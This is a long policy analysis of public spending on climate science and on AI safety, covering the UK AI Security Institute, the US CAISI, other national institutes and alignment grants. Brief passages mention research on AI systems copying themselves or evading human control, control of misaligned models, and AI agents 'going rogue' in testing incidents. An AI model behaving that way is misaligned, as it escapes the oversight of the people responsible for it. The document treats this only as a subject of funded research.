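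Building a satellite costs far more than keeping an old one running. NASA launched Terra, Aqua and Aura between 1999 and 2004 to observe the land, oceans, clouds and atmosphere, and researchers still use their data. The 2026 budget request would have ended all three. Congress instead gave them a total of $30.7 million, 1.4% of the Earth Science budget, according to figures in The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The same law provided $110 million for Landsat Next, a planned mission to photograph the Earth's land. So a climate science budget can rise or fall sharply as a big satellite enters or leaves construction, even if the number of people analysing data stays the same.

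The Energy Department pays for observation from the ground. Its Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility runs three permanent and three mobile observatories that study clouds and how the atmosphere absorbs and reflects heat. The administration had proposed closing the facility, but a bill for 2026 summarised by AGU (2025) included $95 million for it and $372.5 million for the department's earth and environmental sciences. Congress kept the facility open in the final law.

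Other analysts count the same satellites as part of the space budget. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research group, put all US civil space appropriations at $42.6 billion in 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Aerospace Corp. tallies $42.6B in US civil space spending*. The total covers 19 departments and agencies and includes their remote sensing, which the 2027 request would cut by 32%. Anyone comparing space spending with climate spending would have to avoid counting the same satellites in both.

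### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's largest climate observation programme is Copernicus, which runs the Sentinel satellites and provides free data. The 2021 law that created the EU's current space programme gave it €5.4 billion for 2021 to 2027, or about €775 million a year. Copernicus has six services, covering the atmosphere, the oceans, the land, climate change, emergencies and security. Their users include farmers, shipping companies and flood responders as well as climate scientists, so counting the whole budget as climate science overstates spending on climate science.

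Counting only the EU's Copernicus budget understates European public spending on Earth-observation satellites. It leaves out part of the cost of the Sentinel satellites, because the EU shares their development costs with the European Space Agency, whose member states pay for much of the early work through their national space budgets. It also leaves out nearly all of the cost of Europe's weather satellites. EUMETSAT, a separate organisation that European governments fund jointly, operates those.

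The EU also pays for climate research through Horizon Europe, which is worth more than £80 billion over the same seven years. EU law sets a target that at least 35% of it should contribute to climate goals, which would be about £28 billion, or £4 billion a year. The target covers any research that helps to cut emissions or adapt to a warmer climate, including work on cleaner factories and electric vehicles, so this figure is not a climate science budget. The section of the programme that deals most directly with climate also covers energy and transport, and the IEA already includes the climate and energy part in its count of European energy research. Adding Horizon Europe's climate money to the energy total would therefore count some of it twice.

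The United Kingdom has published unusually clear figures for its research bodies, though not for climate science as such. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in its allocations for 2025/26 (DSIT (2025)), divided a research budget of £13.9 billion as follows:

| Recipient | 2025/26 allocation (£ million) | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Environment Research Council | 327 | Geology, ecology, pollution, natural hazards |
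| Met Office | 310 | Weather forecasting |
| UK Space Agency | 668 | Telecommunications, navigation, exploration |
| EU programmes | 2,736 | All subjects in Horizon Europe; Copernicus |

The Natural Environment Research Council is the main British funder of climate research in universities and specialist institutes, but much of its £327 million goes to other environmental subjects. The Met Office is the national weather service and runs one of the world's leading climate modelling centres. The British government counts the Met Office's £310 million as research and development, while the American programme leaves most weather operations out of its climate total, so a British figure that included the Met Office would be too large for a fair comparison.

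These allocations do not show all British funding for climate science. Universities receive £2,359 million through Research England, mostly as general funding that they can spend on any subject, and some of it pays climate scientists. UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the research councils, also has £2,798 million for infrastructure and programmes that cut across them. The allocations are plans rather than final spending, and the department warns that the cost of the EU programmes may change. The £327 million is the clearest single figure for Britain, but actual spending on climate science could be higher or lower.

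### What the research grants show

The other method, searching through individual grants, lets researchers compare countries without waiting for governments to agree on a definition. Indra Overland, of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, and Benjamin Sovacool, of the University of Sussex, used it in 2020 in *The misallocation of climate research funding*. They took 4.3 million grants worth $1.3 trillion from a commercial database called Dimensions. The grants dated from 1950 onwards and came from 333 funders, mostly national research councils, in 37 countries.

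Overland and Sovacool searched the grants' titles and summaries for climate terms. A list of nine terms, including "climate change" and "greenhouse gas", gave a low estimate, and a list of 89 gave a high one. The database's makers had trained an algorithm on grants classified by hand, and it assigned each grant to an academic field. Overland and Sovacool then sorted the fields into natural and technical sciences on one side and social sciences and humanities on the other.

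From 1990 to 2018, climate research received between 2.38% and 4.59% of the grant money. Averaged across the two searches, the natural and technical sciences received $40 billion and the social sciences and humanities $4.6 billion. Overland and Sovacool then read a random sample of 1,500 social science grants to find those about how to reduce emissions, leaving out subjects such as adaptation or the effect of past climates on ancient civilisations. They counted a grant if at least a third of the project was about reducing emissions, and they included work on climate justice and the financial effects of climate policy, so that their choices would count against their own argument.

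They put the money for this research at $393 million, which they say is 5.21% of climate research funding and 0.12% of all research funding. But $393 million is less than 1% of the $44.6 billion total and about 0.03% of $1.3 trillion. The two percentages are consistent if the first refers to the narrower search, and they imply about $1.6 billion. The $393 million may be what the 1,500 sampled grants received, before scaling up to the full set. The amount is small on either reading, but a figure that could be four times too low should not be used in a budget comparison.

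Overland and Sovacool argue that the imbalance is a mistake, because governments know far more about the causes of climate change than about how to get people and politicians to act on it. They reject the idea that natural science simply costs more, pointing out that the average social science grant in their data was slightly larger. But agencies generally buy satellites and research ships, the most expensive part of natural science, through their own budgets rather than competitive grants, so a study of grants would understate the cost of natural science. Overland and Sovacool also concede that some social science is weak. In one review of 15 years of energy research, 29% of 4,444 studies had no research design. An extra dollar for the field might therefore do less good than its small budget suggests. Both are social scientists and declare an interest in more funding for their subject.

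The data cover only competitive grants. China, France and Germany distribute much of their research money as general funding to institutions, and the database can't show what those institutions spent it on. The longer list of search terms inflates the total because it includes "heat pump", "biofuel" and "electric vehicle", which pick up energy technology. The country ranking must also count grants to international teams several times, once for each country taking part. The ten countries that Overland and Sovacool rank highest for social science received $13.9 billion between them, but the two searches averaged $4.6 billion for the whole world, so the broader one can't have found more than $9.2 billion.

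AbdulRafiu, Sovacool and Daniels (2022), in *The dynamics of global public research funding on climate change, energy, transport*, extended this kind of work to energy, transport and industry between 1990 and 2020. They found that research on adapting to climate change received more than any other general area. Energy efficiency, climate information systems, energy storage and solar power were among the best-funded specific topics. Grant data of this kind include both climate science and energy technology, and separating them requires a further judgement.

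The $44.6 billion is too small to serve as a world total for climate science. Over 29 years it averages about $1.5 billion a year, well under half of what American agencies alone reported for 2023. Overland and Sovacool say that their data cover only a fraction of global research funding. They want funders to publish their grants with standard labels, perhaps supervised by a United Nations body, which would give climate science something closer to the IEA's database. Adding up the national figures would not produce a reliable total either. The American figure leaves out most operational satellites, the British one can include a whole weather service, and the European one covers services for farmers and shipping companies as well as scientists. China, which the IEA ranks first for public energy research, is missing.

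## The UK AI Security Institute's budget

Britain's spending on AI safety is easier to find than its spending on climate science. For 2025/26, DSIT allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute and £327 million to the Natural Environment Research Council. The government has since published the institute's planned budget for each year to 2029/30.

### From the taskforce to the 2026 Budget

The institute began in 2023 as a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The government gave it an initial £100 million and asked it to help the country adopt the technology as well as make it safe. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The £100 million was start-up funding rather than an annual budget, so the £66 million for 2025/26 was not necessarily a cut. If the £100 million covered the previous two financial years, the institute's budget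 rose by about a third, from £50 million a year to £66 million.

The AI Security Institute's website gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. That matches its 2025/26 budget but not the plans for later years. In June 2025 the government set departmental budgets several years ahead, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for the institute, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. The science department, DSIT (2025), later divided the £240 million equally over the four years from 2026/27, which gives £60 million a year, 9% less than in 2025/26.

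The £60 million isn't adjusted for inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, it will buy about 16% less in 2029/30 than £66 million bought in 2025/26. DSIT describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations". Over the same four years, it planned to raise its total research budget in real terms and to increase the yearly budget of ARIA, an agency that funds high-risk research, from £220 million to £400 million. DSIT warns that its actual spending may differ from these figures because it can move money between years and programmes.

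The plan changed in October 2026, after AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. The Chancellor, John Healey, promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists the same sum in the Budget itself. Neither gives the number of years the money covers, which greatly affects the institute's yearly budget. The Treasury did say that £23 million for another body, the AI Economics Institute, was for three years.

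| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year (£ million) | Institute's budget in those years (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027/28 only | 120 | 180 |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | 40 | 100 |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | 30 | 90 |

The three-year reading seems most likely, because that period runs from the next financial year to the end of the existing settlement. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £100 million is about $134 million and the original £60 million is about $80 million.

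Some accounts of the Budget give a much larger figure for AI security. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade association techUK counted more than £415 million, of which the institute's £120 million is less than a third. The rest is £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in the country's computer systems. These programmes mostly use AI to defend against diseases and hackers, so most of their money is not for AI safety research. The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate cases where AI agents go rogue. The unit's work is closer to the institute's subject, but responding to incidents is mainly operational work rather than research.

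Future budgets will be harder to trace because the institute is changing departments. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported that a minister had told the Lords the institute would sit in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported a warning from the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

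A move can also change how the government classifies staff costs. According to DSIT's spending memorandum for 2026/27 (DSIT, 2026), the cost of the UK Space Agency's corporate staff changed from capital spending, the category that includes research, to administration when the agency merged into the department. If the Cabinet Office reclassified the institute's managers and policy advisers in the same way, the institute's research budget would appear to fall even if nobody changed jobs.

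### What the money pays for

DSIT's research tables give a single figure for the whole institute. The capital spending table in DSIT's 2026/27 memorandum doesn't list the institute, although it includes items as small as the £0.5 million for the Information Commissioner's Office. Any breakdown therefore has to start from what the institute and ministers have said about its staff and activities.

In its annual report for 2025/26, DSIT (2026) put the institute's technical staff at just over 100. The institute also employs people in policy, operations and strategy, but doesn't give their number. If each employee costs £150,000 a year, including pension, payroll tax and office space, the technical staff would cost about £15 million. Even 250 employees in total would cost £37.5 million, or 57% of the £66 million budget. On these assumptions, at least £28 million a year goes to things other than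 staff, such as computing, contractors and grants.

**Testing and computing.** By the time of the annual report, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, or about one a month since it took its present form in late 2023. Testing takes staff time and computing power. AI companies give the institute access to some models before release, and the value of this access does not appear in any public budget. The institute also uses publicly owned supercomputers funded from other budgets.

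The institute says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants for outside research. This is a total rather than a yearly amount, and it may include money from other funders. One £5 million scheme offers up to £200,000 per project (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*), so it could fund at least 25 projects. If the institute provided the whole £15 million over three years, each year's grants would equal about 8% of its 2025/26 budget.

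The institute briefs ministers, officials and allied governments on what AI systems can do. Its role is advisory, so it has no inspectors or enforcement lawyers to pay for. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. In reply, the minister described its work as scientific research into serious risks (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

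### How much of it is research

DSIT counts the institute's entire £66 million as research and development. British budget rules treat research as a kind of capital spending, even when most of the money pays salaries. DSIT applies the research label broadly, to the Met Office's funding as well as the institute's.

The Frascati definition is stricter, because it counts new test methods but not routine testing or briefings for ministers, even if the briefings describe research. Many evaluations fall between new methods and routine testing, because testers may have to design a harder test when a more capable model makes the old one too easy.

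The table applies these rules to an assumed division of the budget, with managers and buildings shared out in proportion.

| Activity | Assumed share of budget | Part that is research | Research as share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house research and new test methods | 50% | All | 50% |
| Running tests on models | 25% | None to half | 0–12.5% |
| Outside grants | 10% | All | 10% |
| Policy advice | 15% | None | 0% |
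| Total | 100% | | 60–72.5% |

On these assumptions the institute spent between £40 million and £48 million of its £66 million on research. The share for grants is close to the estimate above, but the other three are guesses. These guesses fit a minister's description of the institute, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025), as an organisation that researches risks and develops ways to reduce them. The result depends most on how much routine testing the institute does. If testing took half the budget and in-house research a quarter, and none of the testing counted as research, the research share would fall to 35%, or £23 million.

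### Access to £1.5 billion of computing

The institute also advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing. This is about 23 times its budget for 2025/26, and adding the two figures would badly overstate what Britain spends on AI safety.

The £1.5 billion is the value of machines the institute shares with many other users. They belong to the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded computers for AI research, and to a programme to build an exascale supercomputer, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second. In 2025 the government pledged up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh University, which Pinsent Masons reported would be open to scientists at all British universities. Priority access lets the institute use the machines ahead of other researchers, but most of the computing time can still go to climate modellers, biologists and others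 with good proposals.

Other parts of the government pay for the computers. In 2025/26, UK Research and Innovation's budget included the money for the AI Research Resource. DSIT's memorandum for 2026/27 lists the cost of expanding it under the Digital Economy Unit instead. Counting the computers as AI safety spending would therefore include money that already appears elsewhere in the research budget.

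The £1.5 billion also covers equipment that will last for years. If the machines run for five years, they cost £300 million a year before electricity and staff. If the institute used 5% of their capacity, its share would be worth £15 million a year, a quarter of its planned £60 million; at 1%, it would be worth £3 million. The cost of the capacity it uses is a public contribution to AI safety and belongs in a full account of the institute's resources. Without a figure for that use, it is best to leave the computing out of the total and mention it separately.

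Climate budgets treat computing inconsistently. The American climate research total excludes the Energy Department's supercomputers, but the Met Office's allocation includes its new one. A payment for that machine raises the allocation from £327 million in 2026/27 to £456 million in 2027/28, an increase more than twice the institute's planned budget. A comparison of the Met Office with the institute should either exclude the supercomputer from the Met Office's allocation or add a share of the cost of the national supercomputers to the institute's budget.

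### The change of name and remit

On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was how to stop people from using AI to make images of child abuse.

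The government also said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that other DSIT programmes covered bias, including a competition for projects to make AI systems fairer. A total for AI safety research that includes work on bias would therefore have to count spending outside the institute.

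How much the institute's research changed is less clear. Kyle said that its work would stay the same, and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start. In his letter, Kyle also kept one of alignment researchers' main concerns within the remit, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The new team could still have changed how the institute divides its money, because it added a subject while the budget for the following years fell.

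Research on crime and national security mostly falls outside alignment research, which addresses systems that do something neither their developer nor their user wanted. A chatbot that writes a convincing letter from a bank for a fraudster is doing what its user intends. Preventing this requires safeguards that refuse such requests, or police who can detect the fraud. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is AI safety research, but researchers learn little from it about whether the model is aligned.

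The institute's website lists seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Only one is alignment research in the strict sense. Control research is closely related because it seeks ways to oversee AI systems that may be misaligned. Autonomy research tests whether systems could copy themselves or evade human control, which helps show how much damage a misaligned system could do. The other four mainly concern how people use AI and how well society copes with it.

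If the institute divided its £66 million equally among the seven areas, alignment would receive about £9 million, and alignment and control together about £19 million. The institute probably doesn't divide its money equally, and these sums cover routine testing and policy work as well as research. But even if alignment received three times an equal share, that would be less than half of the budget.

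## AI safety institutes in the United States and other countries

The United States and Britain both set up AI safety institutes in 2023, but the United States has given its institute far less money. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that maintains the country's measurement standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

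### What Congress has given CAISI

Congress provided $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The commonly quoted $10 million a year is therefore correct as an appropriation, but CAISI may have had more or less to spend.

CAISI may have had less than $10 million for 2026 because Congress set that amount as a ceiling. The statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. NIST could follow both instructions and still give CAISI only $7 million. In a letter asking for more NIST funding in 2027, House members (2026) described the $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI, which makes the amount sound more certain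 than it is.

NIST also doesn't always commit its money in the year it receives it. CAISI is part of NIST's programme for critical and emerging technologies, which also covers quantum computing and biotechnology. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that the programme received $154 million in 2025 and committed $139 million. For 2026 NIST planned to commit $223 million, about $20 million more than that year's appropriation, using money left over from earlier years. If CAISI committed the same share of its money as the whole programme did in 2025, it committed about $9 million that year.

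CAISI may have had more than $10 million. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million. The extra $5 million is half of a $10 million loan that CAISI received over 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects. IFP acknowledges that the loan was for a narrower purpose than CAISI's present work, mainly evaluating AI models and helping federal agencies to adopt them safely. Fiscal year 2026 ended on September 30, so unless CAISI has found other money, its resources have since fallen by about a third.

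Whether CAISI's funding is counted as $10 million or $15 million also affects comparisons with Britain. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that the UK institute has almost six times as much funding as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. The UK institute's £66 million for 2025/26 was about $88 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million but 8.8 times $10 million. The larger ratio better compares the two governments' regular funding, because the $15 million included a temporary loan.

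### What CAISI does

CAISI tests advanced models, develops testing methods and advises the rest of the government. It cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who previously led research on aligning language models at OpenAI. But in April 2026 the administration removed a new director after four days, and in June it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

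Only part of this work is AI safety research. The five focus areas that NIST (2026) lists for CAISI are:

- supporting the adoption of AI across the American economy
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The first two items on CAISI's list are about promoting an industry. Tracking competition with China may involve testing Chinese models for weaknesses, but it also involves estimating how far behind their developers are. Work on secure deployment comes closest to AI safety research. Alignment research is not on the list, although some of CAISI's staff have a background in it.

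NIST also does some relevant work outside CAISI. Its Information Technology Laboratory has its own AI programme, and NIST has published guidance on managing AI risks since before CAISI existed. NIST's entire AI budget line was $56 million in 2026 and paid for the equivalent of 82 full-time staff. Its in-house spending on AI safety could therefore be anything from less than $10 million to a little under $56 million. The top of that range is certainly too high, because the budget line also funds measurement science that has little to do with preventing harm.

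### The 2027 request

In April, the administration asked Congress for a much larger CAISI budget in fiscal year 2027. The request would raise it to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a July hearing. About $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems for their capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for research on frontier models and for publishing evaluations of them, with the aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Two months after making the request, the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing.

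NIST's own budget officials give a slightly different figure. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, say that CAISI's budget would rise from $11 million to $28 million. The difference probably comes from counting an inflation adjustment twice. NIST's AI line would grow by $17.0 million, made up of $0.947 million for adjustments to existing costs and $16.053 million for expanding CAISI:

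$10 million + $0.947 million + $16.053 million = $27.0 million

Rounding the first two numbers to a combined $11 million and adding $17.0 million gives $28 million, but $27 million is the safer figure.

The request includes 34 new posts, though NIST expects only 25 full-time equivalents from them in the first year because hiring takes time. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the 34 posts would cost about $12 million a year once filled, leaving about $4 million of the increase for computing, contractors and other costs.

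CAISI's expansion is the only increase in NIST's budget request. The administration wants to cut the agency's total from $1,847 million to $854 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added, but quantum research, biotechnology and basic measurement science would also lose money.

The House Appropriations Committee has proposed less for NIST's laboratories than the administration requested. Its bill provides $725 million for them, excluding community projects. The committee's Democrats put that amount at $119 million below the 2026 level. If CAISI received its full increase under that bill, other NIST laboratories would have to take a larger cut. The Senate's draft supports AI research at NIST, NOAA and the National Science Foundation, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice,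 Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

CAISI doesn't yet have a full-year appropriation for 2027. Like NASA and NOAA, it is funded under the stopgap law, at about $10 million a year.

### Bills to expand CAISI

The Commerce Department created CAISI by its own decision, so a future secretary could abolish it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has sponsored a bill to write it into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved the bill in June 2026. The vote was unanimous, according to FedScoop, and the bill would provide $20 million a year.

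The $20 million would be an authorisation, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. It is also less than the $27 million the administration has requested. Obernolte himself thinks it is too little. He proposed raising it to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported him. At the July hearing, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more resources, partly because the people it needs can earn far more in the private sector.

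Four senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* says that the bill would write CAISI into law and make it easier for the government to hire technical experts. An earlier version passed committee in 2024 but did not become law.

IFP has made the most detailed estimate of what CAISI would need. It listed the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI, worked out how many people each would take, and added computing, contracts and support staff. It checked its staffing assumptions by speaking to organisations that evaluate AI models and looking at bodies such as the UK institute. It estimated that a limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year, very close to the administration's request. This version could run basic tests for the most serious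 risks but would have little capacity for work with industry or other countries. A version that could do everything in the plan would cost $84 million, of which $52 million would go to the four main areas of work and the rest to leadership, support staff, overheads, computing and contracts.

IFP's $84 million estimate depends heavily on the Action Plan, which includes work on international standards, industry partnerships and foreign adoption of AI. Even a fully funded CAISI would therefore spend much of its budget on work other than AI safety research. The estimate also assumes a cost of $350,000 per employee, which IFP admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

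IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. That figure looks too high. The British institute's £66 million is about 0.005% of Britain's roughly £1.3 trillion in annual public spending. The same share of roughly $7 trillion in American federal spending would be about $350 million, which is still 35 times CAISI's appropriation.

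CAISI could also get money from sources other than Congress. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have considerable freedom over how to spend about 70% of the agency's main research account, and could move some of it to CAISI. Other agencies could pay CAISI to test models for them or lend it staff. Borrowed staff wouldn't appear in CAISI's budget, so its appropriation may understate the resources it uses.

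### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended and to try to stop their AI tools from hacking into other people's systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The article mentions no federal funding.

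A few days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and other groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials who already run or hold senior posts elsewhere in the government. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and will not operate as a research laboratory.

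Neither announcement appears to have brought research money. Congress has not passed a regular spending bill since then, so the Force presumably relies on the budgets of the agencies involved. The Force could still affect later budgets. Its report is due on February 1, 2027, counting from Trump's announcement on October 4, and the President's 2028 budget request is legally due the same day. IFP considers that request the administration's best opportunity to ask for a fully funded CAISI.

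### Research institutes in Canada, Singapore, South Korea and Australia

Canada's government promised C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute in April 2024 and opened it that November. That is C$10 million a year (roughly US$7 million), about the same as the United States spends on its own institute. The Canadian institute funds and carries out research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, which supports scientists at Canadian universities. Since part of its budget goes to outside researchers, adding it to a total for public research grants would count some money twice.

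Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, became the country's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The centre started in 2022 with S$50 million, or S$10 million a year if the money covers five years. It also works on privacy technology and other ways of making digital systems trustworthy, so AI safety research receives only part of that money.

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state laboratory, and planned for about 30 staff. The institute evaluates AI systems and studies their risks. Its own budget is unknown, and the laboratory probably pays for some of its offices, computers and administration.

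Australia announced its institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million. Australian budgets normally cover four years, which would make this about A$7.5 million a year. The institute's job is to test AI systems, follow developments in the technology and advise the regulators of particular industries.

### Regulators and coordinating bodies

The European Union's AI Office is mainly a regulator. The European Commission created it in 2024, and by 2025 it had more than 125 staff, some of whom worked on promoting AI and supporting innovation. It enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models and can investigate the companies that make them. The Commission set aside €46.5 million from existing EU funds to set up the office, but it is unclear how many years this covers. In 2025 the Commission also offered about €9 million in contracts for outside experts to help it assess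 dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The value of these contracts is a closer measure of spending on AI safety research than the office's whole budget.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024, is part of an agency that promotes information technology. It writes guides to testing AI systems and coordinates the work of several ministries. In late 2025 the government said it wanted to increase the staff from about 30 to 200, roughly the size of Britain's institute. The Japanese institute's separate budget is unknown, but the expansion, if funded, would make it one of the largest such institutes.

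In January 2025, France announced INESIA, a national institute for evaluating and securing AI. It brings together existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and Inria, the national computer science institute, without creating a new legal organisation. Its budget is unknown. The participating bodies conduct research and pay their own staff, so the cost of the French effort is spread across several budgets that mostly cover other subjects.

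India announced its institute the same month. It is a network of universities and other partners under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year national programme worth about ₹104 billion. The programme's budget for safe and trusted AI is ₹204.6 million, about 0.2% of the total. That is ₹41 million a year, less than half a million US dollars. Much of the universities' research, which includes work on bias and deepfake detection, is outside the UK institute's remit.

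### China

China has no single government institute like Britain's. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and policy institutes presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. Its members, which include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do the research, while the association connects researchers and represents China in international discussions.

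The association's budget is unknown, and so is the amount of public money its members spend on AI safety research. They spend at least some, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests of whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The amount could be larger than the American total, because even a modest share of one state laboratory's budget would exceed $10 million. Any worldwide total that leaves China out is therefore a minimum.

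### The budgets in one table

The table gives each amount in its original currency. Where a government published a total for several years, the yearly figure is that total divided by the number of years. A pledge is money that a government has promised or planned for a programme, whether or not the legislature has approved each year's share. None of the amounts shows what an institute spent.

| Body | Published amount | Amount per year | Date of figure or launch | Status | Main work |
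|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, CAISI | US$10 million for fiscal year 2026 | US$10 million | January 2026 | Appropriated, as a ceiling | Testing, research, standards |
| United States, CAISI | US$27 million for fiscal year 2027 | US$27 million | April 2026 | Requested | Testing, research, standards |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to start the office | Unknown | 2024 | Pledged from existing funds | Regulation |
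| Canada | C$50 million over five years | C$10 million | April 2024 | Pledged | Research |
| Singapore | S$50 million, probably over five years | S$10 million | 2022 | Pledged | Research |
| Australia | A$29.9 million, probably over four years | A$7.5 million | November 2025 | Pledged | Testing, advice |
| India | ₹204.6 million over five years | ₹41 million | March 2024 | Pledged | Research network |
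| Japan | Unknown | Unknown | February 2024 | Unknown | Standards, coordination |
| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | November 2024 | Unknown | Research, testing |
| France | Unknown | Unknown | January 2025 | Unknown | Coordination |
| China | Unknown | Unknown | February 2025 | Unknown | Coordination |

The American, Canadian, Singaporean, Australian and Indian budgets add up to roughly US$30 million a year. The UK institute's planned £60 million, about US$80 million, is more than twice as much. Some of the difference comes from how governments organise the work. Britain put testing, research and grants into a single body with its own budget, while France and China spread them across existing organisations.

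In 2024 three think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Centre for Future Generations and the Center for AI Policy, compared existing and planned institutes. Their comparisons predate the French, Indian and Australian institutes and the budget Britain has set for its institute up to 2029/30. The newer bodies have added little identifiable money: about A$7.5 million a year in Australia and ₹41 million in India. The regular American appropriation is still $10 million, as in 2024, although the models CAISI has to test have become far more capable.

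## Public grants for alignment and AI safety research

The institutes described so far mostly pay their own staff to test models and advise ministers. Governments also give grants to researchers in universities, non-profit groups and companies, and these grants make up much of the public funding for alignment research. Britain, which has the clearest records, has funded alignment and related work through four programmes with separate budgets. The programmes overlap in subject and sometimes in funders.

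### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million, probably the same £15 million in grants that it advertises on its website. In February 2026, the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced another £12 million and the first 60 awards. The £27 million total averages £450,000 per project, and grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

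More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets, and funded 60 projects in eight countries, or about one application in 13. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million at the average award size. That is a rough estimate of how much more money the field could have used from this call, because some of the 41 presumably failed on quality. It is still better evidence about the return on additional funding than the size of the fund.

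Annual spending depends on how long the projects last. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects the institute pays for directly and six to 24 months for the programme in general. If the £27 million is spent over two years, the average is £13.5 million a year. If most projects finish within a year, spending will be higher in that year and then fall.

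It is unclear whether anything will replace the Alignment Project. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February, the UK government promised a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, according to *The Alignment Project*, but it expects to run other academic grants.

The money pays for salaries, computing, software licences, small equipment, travel and some overheads. It does not pay for training or for equipment that will mainly be useful after the project ends. A grant can support a doctoral student for part of a degree but not for all four years. One applicant pointed out that starting within two weeks of the funding agreement left no time to hire anyone. The institute replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetables, but grants this short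 still favour people who already have a team.

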